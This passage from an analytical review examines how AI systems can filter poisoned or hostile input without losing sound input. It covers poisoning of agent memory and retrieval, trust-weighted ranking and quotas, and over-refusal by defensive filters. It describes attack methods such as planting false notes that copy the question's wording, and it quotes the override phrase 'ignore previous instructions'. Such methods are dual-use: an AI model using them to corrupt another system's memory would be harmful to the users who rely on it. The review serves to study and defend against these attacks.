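Ghasemi and Crowley asked whether any method could recover the truth from feedback alone. In their model, a system repeatedly meets a situation, chooses an action and receives scores from several evaluators, but it never sees the action's true quality. An evaluator may be honest in some situations and biased in others. In the disputed situations, fewer than half of the evaluators are honest, and the system doesn't know in advance which ones.

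They prove that no method can succeed under these conditions. The core of the argument is that honest and dishonest evaluators can swap roles without changing the ratings. Suppose ten drivers rate two routes, A and B. Two of them always prefer A, two always prefer B, and six give both routes top marks. These ratings fit two possible worlds:

- Route A is faster, the two drivers who prefer A are honest, and those who prefer B are lying.
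- Route B is faster, the two drivers who prefer B are honest, and those who prefer A are lying.

The app receives identical ratings in both worlds, so it must behave the same way in both, and whatever it chooses is wrong in one of them. Neither a million more ratings nor a better way of combining them, such as taking the median, would help.

The loss in the worse of the two worlds is at least:

¼ × Δ × μ × T

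T is the number of decisions, μ is the share of them that fall in disputed situations, and Δ is the difference in quality between the right and wrong actions. The loss grows in direct proportion to T, which means that the system never learns. (The paper's written proof keeps the dishonest scores fixed from one world to the other, which doesn't quite make the feedback identical. The swap in the example does.)

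The theorem assumes that the truth stays the same, but the swap also applies when the truth changes over time. Suppose A was the faster route yesterday. If the drivers who prefer B are honest, the traffic has changed and the app should follow them, but if they are lying, nothing has changed and the app should ignore them. A filter that uses only the ratings can't tell the real change from the attack.

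If the app could safely assume that most drivers with a clear preference were honest, it could trust the route that the majority preferred. Signed trust, which reverses the votes of hostile raters, relied on a similar assumption and failed when it didn't hold. The assumption is weakest just after a real change, when honest people repeating what used to be true outnumber the few who have noticed the change.

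An audit can distinguish a real change from an attack because its result differs between the two worlds. For the routes, someone could drive both and time them. In the model, each audit shows whether the action the system chose was good. Without audits, the two worlds look the same forever. The audits also have to cover the disputed situations. If a share μ of decisions is disputed and the system audits a share q of all decisions at random, it waits on average 1/(qμ) decisions for a useful audit. With 5% of decisions audited and 10% disputed, that is 200 decisions, and the system may need several such audits to be confident.

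Ghasemi and Crowley also prove that random audits are enough in their model, provided that each evaluator's pattern of honesty is simple enough to learn and the audits are right more often than chance. Apart from a term for small biases that the system chooses to tolerate, the total loss of their audit-based method grows roughly with the square root of the number of decisions. After 100 times as many decisions, the loss is only about ten times as large, so the average loss per decision keeps falling.

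Their simulation had two honest evaluators, three who told the truth in half the situations and reversed it in the other half, and five who gave everything top marks. Taking the median score did worse than a standard method that did not try to resist bias. Auditing about one decision in 20 gave most of the possible benefit, but when auditing fewer than one in 100, the system failed to learn which evaluators to trust.

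In the simulation, the liars never changed tactics, nobody interfered with the audits, and the evaluators' patterns of honesty stayed the same over time. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a system that must follow a changing world. Such a system fairly clearly needs continued audits, because earlier results can't show what is true after conditions change.

The impossibility also applies only to systems that have nothing except people's ratings, and many systems have other evidence. A navigation app can use the movements of phones, and a bank eventually learns which payments its customers dispute. Such evidence can serve the same purpose as audits, as long as the attacker can't fake it too.

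### What each view can take from this

These results count most against the idea that a screen can recognise an attack by how unusual the input is. A screen can still catch crude attacks, and Kloft and Laskov show that it can keep an attacker with a small share of the traffic from moving a stable system far. There is good reason to use one where the right answers rarely change. Elsewhere, it needs a way to send surprising items for checking instead of discarding them.

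A source's record is useful evidence if people who are honest about one subject tend to be honest about others. But the theorem allows for evaluators who are honest except where it matters, and a long record of correct arithmetic is no evidence that they can be trusted there. Supporters of using records to judge sources can reply that most contributors aren't like that, and that audits can expose those who are.

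People who prefer to limit influence can cite the 15-second error in the illustration and the effect of smaller updates on the prepared model. Limiting influence can contain the damage without identifying the attacker, but it also slows adaptation to real changes. Storing a rejected report only helps if something later shows that the report was right. A small trusted set can show this if the developer keeps it up to date.

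An agent that restricts the use of outside information can wait until it has to act before checking whether a change is real. When the user phones a supplier to confirm a new account number, the call is an audit made at the point where a mistake would lose money. This seems to me the most efficient response to the theorem for agent memory. It helps less with a model that learns from millions of ratings, because no single payment prompts a check.

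Reviewing batches gives a developer time to run audits before a new version reaches anyone, but an out-of-date answer key would undo much of this benefit. The gradual attack on the picture model is also a reason to keep copies from well before the last release.

### What would settle the question for a deployed system

A useful test would mix real changes with attacks made to look like them. The developer could start with records of a working system in which the dates of real changes are known, such as the days roads opened and closed. Testers would then insert false changes that match the real ones in size, speed and number of contributors. Without this matching, a filter could score well just by rejecting whatever was largest or most sudden.

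The testers should also know how the filter works and be free to adapt to it, since success against attacks that ignore a defence is weak evidence of success against attacks designed to get past it. They should report the share of real changes the system learned, how long it took, the share of false changes it learned, and how much harm each mistake did. Average accuracy would hide most of this, because a system whose filter ignored every new road could still give good directions on the thousands of roads that had stayed the same.

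The test would need to include many changes. Oda's detector made no mistakes in 40 runs, but that result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%. Lowering that limit to 1% by the same standard would take about 370 runs without a mistake.

Finally, the developer should repeat the test with different numbers of audits, including none. If a filter still separated matched changes from matched attacks without any audits, it must be using other information that the attackers couldn't copy, and the developer could find out what it was. If it succeeded only with audits, the developer would need to know whether they could be done in time. A driver can check a new bridge in an afternoon, but it may take months to find out whether a new medical treatment works, and the system has to decide what to do with the reports in the meantime.

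## Can a trust threshold stop attacks and keep useful input?

Most trust filters score each item and use a threshold to decide which to refuse. Even an accurate filter can refuse more sound items than hostile ones, because sound items are usually far more common. Suppose a system receives 9,900 sound items and 100 hostile ones, and its filter catches 83% of the hostile items and wrongly refuses 1.5% of the sound ones. The filter then stops 83 hostile items and refuses about 149 sound ones.

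The same filter looks much better or worse if the share of hostile input changes:

| Hostile share | Hostile items stopped | Hostile items let in | Sound items refused | Share of refusals that were sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8 | 2 | 150 | 95% |
| 1% | 83 | 17 | 149 | 64% |
| 10% | 830 | 170 | 135 | 14% |

Refusing 149 sound items to stop 83 hostile ones is worthwhile if letting in a hostile item does more than 1.8 times as much harm as refusing a sound one.

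### Choosing the threshold

Let p be the probability that an item is hostile, given its score. Let A be the cost of accepting a hostile item and R the cost of refusing a sound one. Accepting the item costs pA on average and refusing it costs (1 − p)R, so the filter should refuse it if:

p > R / (A + R)

If accepting a hostile input does 50 times as much harm as rejecting a sound one, the filter should reject any input with more than about a 2% chance of being hostile. Among inputs right at that threshold, it would reject 50 sound ones for every hostile one.

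The difficulty is that p depends on h, the share of all input that is hostile. By Bayes' rule, the filter should refuse an item if:

(how common its score is among hostile items) / (how common it is among sound items) > (R / A) × (1 − h) / h

With the same losses and h at 1%, the filter should refuse an item only if its score is at least about twice as common among hostile items as among sound ones. If h is 0.1%, the score must be 20 times as common among hostile items. If h is 10%, the filter should refuse even some items whose scores are five times as common among sound items.

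Developers seldom know h, because they can count the items they refuse but not the hostile ones that got in. They can estimate it if they know the filter's catch rate d and its false refusal rate f:

h = (share of items refused − f) / (d − f)

In the opening example, the filter refuses 2.32% of items, which gives the correct estimate of 1% for h. But if the developer believes that f is 2% instead of 1.5%, the estimate falls to 0.4%. The catch rate is just as uncertain, because it comes from tests on known attacks. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) lists 21 published evaluations of filters for documents that a model looks up, and several of them used poisoned documents made with the same method, PoisonedRAG. A threshold that works well against PoisonedRAG may work badly against other attacks. Attackers also choose when to attack, so h can be close to zero for months and very high for a day.

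The loss R also varies. The only report of a new bridge is far more useful than the thousandth report of a traffic jam, but under a single threshold both need the same level of trust to be accepted.

A filter can reduce these problems by sending doubtful items for checking. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* examines filters that can pass, block or escalate a document. Suppose a check always gives the right answer and the loss from making it is 0.4 times the loss from refusing a sound item, with A still 50 times R. The policy with the lowest expected loss is then to accept items with less than a 0.8% chance of being hostile, refuse those above 60%, and check everything in between. The developer no longer needs a precise value of h, but someone has to do the checking.

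### A filter with no good setting

Changing a threshold helps only if hostile and sound items tend to get different scores. *CamoDocs* (2026) tested ten thresholds for TrustRAG, a filter that removes retrieved documents that are too similar to each other. TrustRAG filters what a model reads for one answer, not what a system stores, but choosing a threshold involves the same problem.

No TrustRAG threshold came close to preserving the accuracy of the unfiltered model. Without the filter or any attack, the model answered 29.13% of 1,157 questions correctly, compared with 3.28% when it had no documents. At most settings, TrustRAG removed about 98% of the documents and accuracy fell to around 5%, so retrieving documents barely helped. The most permissive setting still removed 63.87% and left accuracy at 12.62%. That setting also let 24.98% of attacks succeed, compared with roughly 10% at the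 strict settings.

This result comes from one filter on one set of questions, and other filters may be better at separating good input from bad. But a developer who tested TrustRAG only under attack could mistake the 10% attack success rate for good protection, when the filter had mostly just removed the documents.

### Moderate strictness in 2019

*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019) was an early attempt to find how strict a filter should be for a system that learns continuously. The paper's system sorts items into two classes and adjusts its weights after every example it accepts. The attacker knows the filter's rule and sends only examples that pass it.

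They studied two kinds of attacker. A "semi-online" attacker knows the whole stream of clean data in advance, can insert examples anywhere in it and cares only about the final model. A "fully-online" attacker knows only the data that has arrived so far, can insert examples only at fixed points and tries to cause as many mistakes as possible while the model learns. The fully-online attacker is more realistic but harder to analyse.

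A filter that only limits the size of an example's numbers always lets a semi-online attacker take over very quickly, because each poisoned example can remove a fixed fraction of the remaining distance between the current model and the attacker's target. If each example removes 10% of the remaining distance, the attacker covers 90% of the original distance with 22 examples and 99% with 44. A tighter limit slows the attack but also rejects more clean data.

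Other filters can make the attacker's target unreachable. In this kind of model, an example labelled "legitimate" pushes the weights in the direction of its own numbers, and one labelled "spam" pushes them the opposite way. Suppose a single number describes each message, with legitimate mail centred on 4 and spam on −4. If the filter accepts anything within 3 of the centre for its label, legitimate examples range from 1 to 7 and spam from −7 to −1. All of these examples correctly push the weight up, so an attacker can't push it down, however many they send. If the filter accepts anything within 5, the attacker can push the weight down by sending −1 labelled "legitimate".

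Wang and colleagues proved versions of this result for the sphere and slab rules, which measure an example's distance from the centre of its class. The slab rule did best, and in their experiments it could make the target unreachable while keeping 70% to 80% of clean examples. Some attacks also failed when somebody other than the attacker labelled the examples, depending on which examples the attacker could find.

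These proofs assume that the developer sets up the filter with clean data. The first version of Wang and colleagues' paper also introduced powerful attacks for when the attacker can poison that starting data. Steinhardt and colleagues had already found this weakness in the same two rules. Even perfect tuning of the threshold helps little if the attacker has helped define what counts as normal.

For the fully-online attacker, the difficulty of the task mattered as much as the filter. Wang and colleagues compared two invented tasks with the same learner, the same size limit and one poisoned example for every ten clean ones. In the easy task, each clean example contained everything the learner needed to know, and the attacker could cause mistakes on at most 10% of clean examples. In the hard task, the learner had to learn 10,000 separate weights and each clean example gave information about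 only one, so the attacker could almost certainly cause mistakes on at least half of the first million clean examples.

They then tested the filters on real data: medical records of breast tumours, film reviews, handwritten digits, and pictures of bags and sandals. Poison made up 10% of each stream, and they set each filter to keep 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% or 100% of clean examples. The error rate was usually lowest at 70% or 90%, because looser filters let in too much poison and stricter ones slowed learning. Extreme strictness can even help the attacker, because if a filter rejects all clean examples but still accepts some poisoned ones, the system learns only from the poison.

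In these tests, the best filter typically refused between a tenth and a third of sound input. This suggests avoiding very strict or very loose thresholds, but the same setting may not suit a live system. The models were simple, the right answers never changed, and the researchers found the best threshold by measuring errors at a known level of attack, which a developer with a live system doesn't know.

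A later ServiceNow paper, *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning*, describes a more systematic way to set defences, based on calculating how much damage an attacker who adapts during learning could do. The method reduced errors in a simple test that involved estimating the averages of 50 sets of random numbers.

### False notes about playlists

*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) measured how well an agent's memory works while it contains poisoned data. It tested Aegis, an open-source memory product from Karunanidhi's own company, with questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions whose answers are hidden in long chat histories. For each question, Aegis retrieves 15 notes, and a language model answers from those notes alone or says that it doesn't know.

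For 120 of the questions, another model wrote a plausible false answer and three short exchanges that stated it in the question's wording. These 360 false notes made up 1.2% of the store. For example, one user had 20 Spotify playlists, but the false notes gave the number as 15. The notes contained no instructions, and nobody revised them to get past the defences.

Accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300. A false note ranked first for every question, and false notes filled three of the 15 retrieved places (20%), so essentially every planted note reached the model that answered.

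Aegis screens each note before storing it. It checks the note's format, looks for passwords and other secrets, applies rules for spotting hidden instructions, and has a language model judge notes from untrusted sources. The screen rejected none of the 360 false notes.

The screen worked fairly well against the attacks it was designed to stop. The 83% and 1.5% in the opening example appear together in the paper's abstract, but in its detailed results no version of the screen achieved both. The full screen caught 83% of attacks that hide instructions in outside content and wrongly refused 3.5% of harmless sentences full of suspicious words. A version without the language model wrongly refused 1.5% of those sentences but caught only 62% of the attacks. Both versions refused at most about 0.1% of ordinary text.

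The next table applies Karunanidhi's measured rates to 10,000 items, 100 of which contain hidden instructions:

| Screen | Attacks stopped | Sound items refused, ordinary text | Sound items refused, suspicious words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis without a language model | 62 | about 10 | 149 |
| Full Aegis | 83 | about 10 | 347 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as sole judge | 93 | about 0 | 347 |
| ProtectAI DeBERTa v2 | 66 | 386 | 4,237 |

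The number of sound items that full Aegis refuses therefore depends on who uses it. A family assistant would lose very little, while an assistant for a security team, whose notes are full of phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", could lose about 35 times as much.

No threshold could have made the screen effective against the false notes. Karunanidhi argues that a better screen would fail too, because nothing in a note's text shows whether a user has 15 playlists or 20. This is convincing for private facts and for screens that look only at the note. A language model might recognise a false statement about a well-known fact, and a screen could compare new notes with the ones already stored. But 78 of LongMemEval's 500 questions are about facts that change, so a screen that rejected every note contradicting a stored one would also keep out true updates.

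### How much trust can outweigh similarity

Since the screen let the false notes in, the remaining defence was the order in which Aegis retrieves notes. It gives each note a score:

score = w_s × similarity to the question + w_t × trust + smaller terms

A note's trust value depends on how the note arrived. Notes from the user's own conversations get 0.7, and notes from untrusted sources, such as web pages, get 0. The planted notes were all marked untrusted.

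Suppose the smaller terms are equal. A true note from the user then ranks above a false outside note if:

w_s × (similarity of true note) + 0.7 × w_t > w_s × (similarity of false note)

Rearranging gives the largest advantage in similarity that trust can outweigh:

similarity of false note − similarity of true note < 0.7 × w_t / w_s

At the default setting, w_t is 0.15 and w_s is 0.60, so the margin is 0.7 × 0.15 / 0.60 = 0.175. The false notes contained wording copied from the questions and were 0.32 more similar to them than the true notes were. This gap is larger than the margin, so the default defence should have failed. It did fail, with an accuracy of 0.317, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 0.300 with no defence.

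Karunanidhi then raised w_t to 0.35 and lowered w_s to 0.45, which widened the margin to 0.544. False notes ranked first for only 2% of questions, and accuracy rose to 0.475.

But all outside notes in these tests were false, so the trust label revealed which notes were false. Karunanidhi built two more stores to test cases where it didn't. One contained the same poison, but about 19% of its notes were harmless outside notes that held no answers. The other had no poison, and the notes that held the answers came from outside.

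| Contents of the store | No trust weighting | Default (w_t = 0.15) | Higher (w_t = 0.35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison is the only outside content | 0.300 | 0.317 | 0.475 |
| Poison and harmless outside notes | 0.317 | not tested | 0.700 |
| No poison, answers come from outside | 0.858 | not tested | 0.042 |

The 0.700 makes the result look better than it is, because the higher weight also removed irrelevant notes that might have confused the model. The fall from 0.858 to 0.042 is the most important result. The system retrieved none of the notes that held an answer for any of the 120 questions. In 96% of cases the model responded with a form of "I don't know", which is at least safer than a false answer.

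### Why the higher weight shut out true notes

A margin of 0.544 is very large when a perfect match scores 1. An outside note that matched the question perfectly would still rank below any of the user's own notes with a similarity above 0.456. Fifteen of the user's notes above that level would fill every place, and each store held around 250 notes per question.

The higher weight kept out true outside notes more thoroughly than false ones. In the main test, false notes still took 8.8% of the retrieved places, or about 1.3 of the three planted for each question. The attacker had written them to match the question, which people writing honest web pages have no reason to do.

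The benefit of the higher weight depends on how often attackers strike and how often true answers come from outside. Karunanidhi expects losses to be proportional to the share of answers that come from outside, so if that share is 10%, the system loses about 10% of the questions it could have answered. Based on the main test's figures, the higher weight gains 0.175 correct answers per attacked question and loses 0.816 per question with an outside answer. It therefore increases correct answers overall only if there are at least 4.7 attacked questions for every question with an outside answer. A developer who thinks a false answer is worse than no answer would accept a lower ratio, but would still have to estimate the actual ratio.

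Karunanidhi concludes that no trust weight is usable in a formula of this kind. By copying the question, an attacker can gain an advantage about as large as the normal spread of similarity in the store, so a margin wide enough to stop the attacker also stops most honest outside notes.

That may well be right for stores like these, but the paper tested only two settings. With w_s at 0.60, a w_t of 0.28 would give a margin of 0.327, just above the attacker's average advantage. True outside notes would then have a better chance, especially on subjects where the user has fewer than 15 similar notes. An attacker could respond by matching the questions more closely, so this setting might not work for long.

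### A quota for outside notes

Karunanidhi proposes replacing the trust weight with a quota that would limit how many retrieved notes can come from untrusted sources but reserve room for some. Aegis might fill at least 12 of its 15 places with the user's own notes and leave up to three for outside ones, ranking each group by similarity alone. An attacker could take at most three places, however well the false notes matched, and a true outside note would no longer be ranked against 250 trusted ones.

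Nobody has tested the quota, and the published results suggest that its size would be hard to choose. The attack used three false notes per question and took three places, so a quota of three would have let them all in. A quota of one would have kept out two of them, but it could also keep out evidence, since some questions need several notes to answer. When the answers came from outside and trust had no weight, outside notes filled about half of the 15 places.

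A quota also doesn't favor true outside notes over false ones. If both come from the web, the false notes are likely to take the reserved places because they match the question better. The quota would work best when the user's own notes already contain the answer, since it guarantees that the model receives them. The model would still have to rely on the right notes, so it should also be given the source of each one.

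The quota also depends on accurate labels. Karunanidhi accepts that an attacker must not be able to change them, and cites Louck's work on laundering, in which an agent's own summary makes outside text look trusted. Blocking risky actions would not make up for inaccurate labels, because it doesn't prevent wrong answers.

### Beyond one system

The margin can be calculated the same way for any system that adds a trust score to a similarity score. The harm a given margin does is less certain, because it depends on how widely similarity scores vary, which differs between stores and between the programs that measure similarity. Karunanidhi used one such program, one answering model and one kind of memory, personal conversations. With 120 questions, a figure such as 0.475 is also uncertain by about 0.09 in either direction.

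Nous, a memory system described in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026), shows a similar conflict. It stores a probability for each possible answer and updates it with every report. A report's reliability is the lower of two numbers, one for its source and one for how confident its wording is, so an attacker can't earn trust by sounding certain.

When Nous rated the attacker's source at 0.2, 50 false reports against four true ones never changed its answer. The defence worked for ratings up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55. This makes sense when there are two possible answers, because a source that is right half the time provides no evidence, however many reports it sends.

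The same barrier also blocked some true corrections from distrusted sources. When the corrections came from a source rated 0.3, average accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. It was 88% where conflicting reports were rare and 21% where they were common. These were small artificial tests in which Singh assigned the ratings by hand. They suggest that the conflict between stopping attacks and keeping useful input isn't limited to Aegis's formula, but that some useful input can still get through.

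### Testing poison and true outside notes together

None of Karunanidhi's stores mixed false outside notes with outside notes that held the answers, and that mix matters most for an agent that reads the web. A decisive experiment would put both kinds in the same store and vary the number of each separately. For example, outside notes could supply 0%, 10%, 25% or 50% of the answers, while attackers targeted anywhere from none to all of the questions.

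The testers would compare several trust weights between 0.15 and 0.35, several quotas and a complete ban on outside notes. They would repeat the comparison with different similarity measures and at least one other memory system. The attackers should know which defence they face, since someone who knows the quota can write exactly enough notes to fill it. The testers should count false answers separately from "I don't know", and report accuracy separately for attacked questions and for those with outside answers.

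If one setting kept accuracy high on both kinds of question across most of these conditions, Karunanidhi would be wrong that a trust weight can't work if the setting was a trust weight, or right that a quota can if it was a quota. If every setting that stopped the poison also lost the true outside notes, developers would need to use outside checks instead of looking for a better threshold. Karunanidhi's four runs with mixed stores cost $11.22, so a hundred more would cost about $280.

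## What is lost when nobody is attacking, and whose input it is

On most days nobody attacks a self-learning system, so every item its filter rejects is a false rejection. The loss depends on how often the filter acts on harmless input and whether the system can learn the same thing elsewhere. It also depends on whose input the filter rejects, because a filter that flags unusual items will mostly reject input from unusual people.

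### Four defences on harmless conversations

Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured what four memory defences do when there is no attack. An assistant read 150 messages from each of five long conversations and stored what seemed worth remembering. It then answered 255 questions, retrieving ten memories for each. The defences worked as follows:

- Sanitization blocks messages containing typical attack phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions".
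- Provenance checking blocks messages that did not come from the user.
- Anomaly detection asks a language model whether each message looks suspicious.
- Reranking asks the model whether to trust each retrieved memory, and withholds those it distrusts.

Bhowmik ran each defence three times and compared the answers with those of an undefended assistant:

| Defence | Harmless items judged | Refused | Change in accuracy | Extra tokens |
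|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitization | 2,250 | 0 | +0.7 points | 0% |
| Provenance checking | 2,250 | 0 | +0.8 points | 0% |
| Anomaly detection | 2,250 | 9 | +4.7 points | 1.5% |
| Reranking | 7,650 | 169 | +0.6 points | 3.0% |

No defence caused a detectable loss of accuracy, but the margins of error ran from 2.4 to 4.6 points, so a loss of a point or two could have gone unnoticed. The gain of 4.7 points is probably not a real benefit. Blocking a message changes the memories the model writes afterwards, and scores vary a lot from one set of memories to another. One conversation's score moved by 9 points even under provenance checking, which blocked nothing.

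Reranking withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions, for a total of 169 removals. An annotator who could not see the answers examined 50 of these and found only 2 that the memory's content justified at all. Of the other 48, 26 removed a memory that was relevant to the question, but only 3 of those turned a right answer into a wrong one. If that rate of 3 in 50 is typical, the 169 removals made about 10 of 765 answers wrong, or 1.3%. A loss that small is within the margin of error, so accuracy could look unchanged even if nearly every removal was a mistake.

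The reranker received only a short memory, without the question or the original message. It evaluated each memory again at every retrieval, so it withheld each distrusted memory 2.4 times on average. Bhowmik suggests giving it the question and the original message, but has not tested this.

A developer can conclude very little from the two filters that never fired. The conversations carried no record of where messages came from, so the software treated every message as the user's own and provenance checking had nothing to refuse. This result is no evidence of how the filter would behave in an assistant that also reads e-mails and web pages. Sanitization could have fired, but people chatting about their lives rarely write "ignore previous instructions". All three runs used the same 750 messages, and a fixed list of phrases gives the same result every time, so the repeat runs added no evidence.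 Even for chat of this kind, zero rejections in 750 messages is compatible with a false rejection rate of up to about 0.4%.

Small losses in accuracy are also easy to measure wrongly. An earlier version of the study reported that reranking lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, but 2.9 of those points came from comparing two different language models. Losses can be much larger elsewhere. Bhowmik cites a test of prompt injection defences in which one detector's false alarms cut the share of tasks that GPT-4o completed from 69.0% to 41.5%, with no attack under way.

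### Filtering permissions by source

A source filter did far more damage in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, whose test also had no attackers. One language model read an organisation's history in instalments and kept a memory of who was allowed to do what. Another model then used only that memory to decide whether to make purchases, change computer systems or trade shares.

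With no filter, the agents carried out 93.1% of legitimate requests and 23.5% of unauthorised ones, because the memory had recorded some permissions wrongly. The filter kept a permission only if every source cited for it was entitled to grant it. With the filter, the agents carried out 7.3% of unauthorised requests, but only 53.2% of legitimate ones overall and 28% in finance.

Many of the deleted permissions were genuine but cited a colleague as well as the person who gave them. Suppose a manager approves lunch orders of up to $6,000 and an assistant later mentions the approval in a message. If the memory cites both people, the filter deletes the permission, because every source must qualify. The more sources a permission has, the more likely the filter is to delete it. If each source independently has an 80% chance of qualifying, the filter keeps 80% of permissions with one source and 51%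 of those with three.

Several differences explain why this filter reduced performance so much and Bhowmik's defences so little. This filter had real information about sources, while Bhowmik's provenance check had none. The histories were full of amendments, outdated statements and remarks by people with no authority, which are rarer in friendly conversation. An assistant with ten memories can often answer a question without one of them, but a purchase depends on a single permission. Asking the user can reduce the loss, as it did in Motwani's test, where agents with enforced labels still completed 86% of requests unaided. Developers should expect a loss like Bhowmik's where many memories support the same answer, and a much larger one where the outcome depends on a single record.

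The same study found a remedy that doesn't reject any input. When the model rebuilt its memory from the full history every three instalments, unauthorised actions fell from 27.7% to 4.3% on average, and legitimate ones rose slightly, from 94.5% to 96.0%. However, the model had to read up to three times as much text. The timing of the rebuild also mattered: in one purchasing test, the unauthorised rate was 2.5% when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages, but 48.1% when two ordinary updates followed it.

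Another remedy was to instruct the model to record only permissions that an authorised person had granted. This worked well for purchasing and finance, but in cybersecurity it raised the rate of unauthorised actions from 10.5% to 20.4%. In cybersecurity, the model wrote more updates in the wrong format, and the software rejected them. If a rejected update would have cancelled a permission, that permission stayed in force. False rejection can therefore make a system less safe as well as less useful.

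### Sound memories that fail a stricter check

A filter can also check each new memory against the conversation it came from. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) examined 400 memories that language models had written from two collections of long conversations. Each memory cited the passages it was based on, but those passages did not fully support 42.5% of the memories in one collection and 51.0% in the other. When Liu and Zhao searched more of the earlier conversation, they found support for about 60% of these doubtful memories, whose only fault was an incomplete citation.

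They then had three language models decide which memories to admit, first from the cited passages alone and then with the wider history:

| Model | Sound memories with incomplete citations kept: citations only | Same, with wider history | Unsupported memories admitted: citations only | Same, with wider history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 82% | 94% | 85% | 81% |
| Gemma | 58% | 96% | 67% | 77% |
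| Llama | 86% | 98% | 83% | 90% |

The wider history saved many sound memories, but two of the three models also admitted more unsupported ones. These were often close to the truth. In one conversation, a woman hoped to set up a sports academy, but the memory stated that she was "actively building" it.

More detailed checking could exclude nearly all sound memories. Liu and Zhao asked the models to confirm four extra details, all true, about memories already known to be sound. The memories themselves did not change. Qwen still admitted 98.1% of them, down from 99.4%, but Llama's admission rate fell from 97.4% to 35.5% and Gemma's from 93.3% to 2.6%.

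Small doubts multiply when an item has to pass every check. If a model judges each detail separately and accepts a true one with probability a, then:

share admitted with four extra checks = share admitted before × a⁴

Under these simple assumptions, Llama accepted each true detail about 78% of the time and Gemma about 41%. A designer who adds a question to a checklist therefore needs to test how it affects sound items.

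Losing a memory can be as harmful as distorting it. On questions that depended on one particular memory, removing it raised the failure rate by 93 to 99.5 percentage points, while replacing it with a distorted version raised it by 84 to 93. These questions exaggerate the everyday harm because they couldn't be answered from any other memory.

### Corrections that a model judge fails to recognise

Users' corrections are especially valuable because they often concern mistakes that the system can't find by itself. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user objected to a reply. They left out objections based on personal preference, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan. Two language models then revised each reply, once with the user's feedback and once without. Neither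 model was trained on the feedback, so this tested only whether the feedback contained useful information.

The larger model, Gemini 3 Flash, fixed the problem in 70% of cases without feedback and 89% with it. The smaller one, Qwen3-8B, went from 26% to 53%. In a separate test with planted errors, even just telling the smaller model that its answer was wrong raised its success rate from 49% to about 60%.

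A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. In cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, Gemini preferred that revision 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

The judge seems to share the blind spots of the models it judges. When Gemini 3 Flash was the judge, it picked the better answer in 88% of cases where it could fix the error without feedback, and in 72% of cases where it had needed feedback. The judge was also biased towards style, and revisions made without feedback tended to improve style rather than content.

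The evidence from real conversations is weaker than it appears from these figures, because another model judged whether each problem had been fixed, and its agreement with human reviewers was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was much better for the planted errors, at 0.81, and there the judge preferred the corrected answer in 55% of cases for the larger model and 81% for the smaller. The effect is probably real, but may be smaller than the results from real conversations suggest.

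I infer that using the judge as a trust filter, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not do, would reject much of what the system most needs to learn. Suppose a developer accepts a correction only if the judge prefers the corrected answer. Of the 215 real cases in which only feedback led the larger model to a fix, the filter would accept about 73 and reject 142. It would more readily accept corrections that the system could have worked out alone, which teach it less. A judge that could read the user's objection, run code or look up a source might do better.

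### Whose writing a quality filter removes

Filters that rely on a contributor's record disadvantage newcomers, and those that rely on resemblance to the majority disadvantage people who differ from it. Language models are an example even before their release, because developers use quality filters to choose which web text to train them on.

One common method measures how surprising a small language model finds a text:

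perplexity = exp(average of −log p)

Here p is the probability that the small model gave to each word before seeing it. If p is always 1/50, the perplexity is 50. The filter drops texts with high perplexity, including both meaningless strings of words and sensible writing in a dialect the small model has rarely seen. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such filters remove minority dialects and languages with little text online. When Wikipedia is the standard, the remaining text is mostly neutral, semi-formal Standard American English.

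In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) measured a related problem: how filters for harmful content treat mentions of different groups. They ran two word lists and two trained classifiers on English sentences from the web. Two linguistics students reviewed a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged.

How often sentences about a group were flagged depended heavily on the filter. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, a list of sexual words flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged fewer of those mentioning transgender people (3.5%) than cisgender people (5.7%). Of the flagged sentences mentioning Central Americans, the list of sexual words flagged 99%, while the two classifiers flagged 8% and 0.4%.

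These comparisons leave out sentences that no filter flagged, so they don't show what share of each group's mentions the filters would remove. The sample of 500 also deliberately included many cases on which the systems disagreed. Anyone can write a sentence that mentions a group, so the audit doesn't measure whose dialect gets filtered out.

Strict quality filtering can still produce better models. In *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), German language models trained several times on a small, high-quality collection beat models trained once on a larger, less filtered one. The advantage held even after seven passes through the same text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) is more moderate, concluding that filtering is most useful for removing bad text in bulk and that very small "golden" collections lack diversity.

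A filter can improve average scores while making a model worse for some people. *FineVision* (2025) describes a 2024 study of training data made of paired images and text. Keeping only the English pairs raised scores on tests centred on Western countries but weakened the model's understanding of other cultures and its performance for underrepresented socioeconomic groups.

A better filter would separate difficult items from wrong ones. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026) makes this distinction for speech recognition in Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin. A recording of someone switching between languages in a noisy market may be hard to recognise but have an accurate transcript. A clear recording with the wrong transcript teaches the system something false. An automatic check may give both a low score. The paper sensibly recommends keeping the first kind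 with a suitable weight, correcting or removing the second, and letting native speakers settle doubtful cases, but it leaves this kind of review to future work.

### Hospitals whose patients are different

Federated learning lets hospitals train a model together without pooling their records. Each participant sends a server changes to the shared model's weights, called updates. The server normally averages the updates, so one hostile participant can move the model a long way. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that is less affected by extreme updates.

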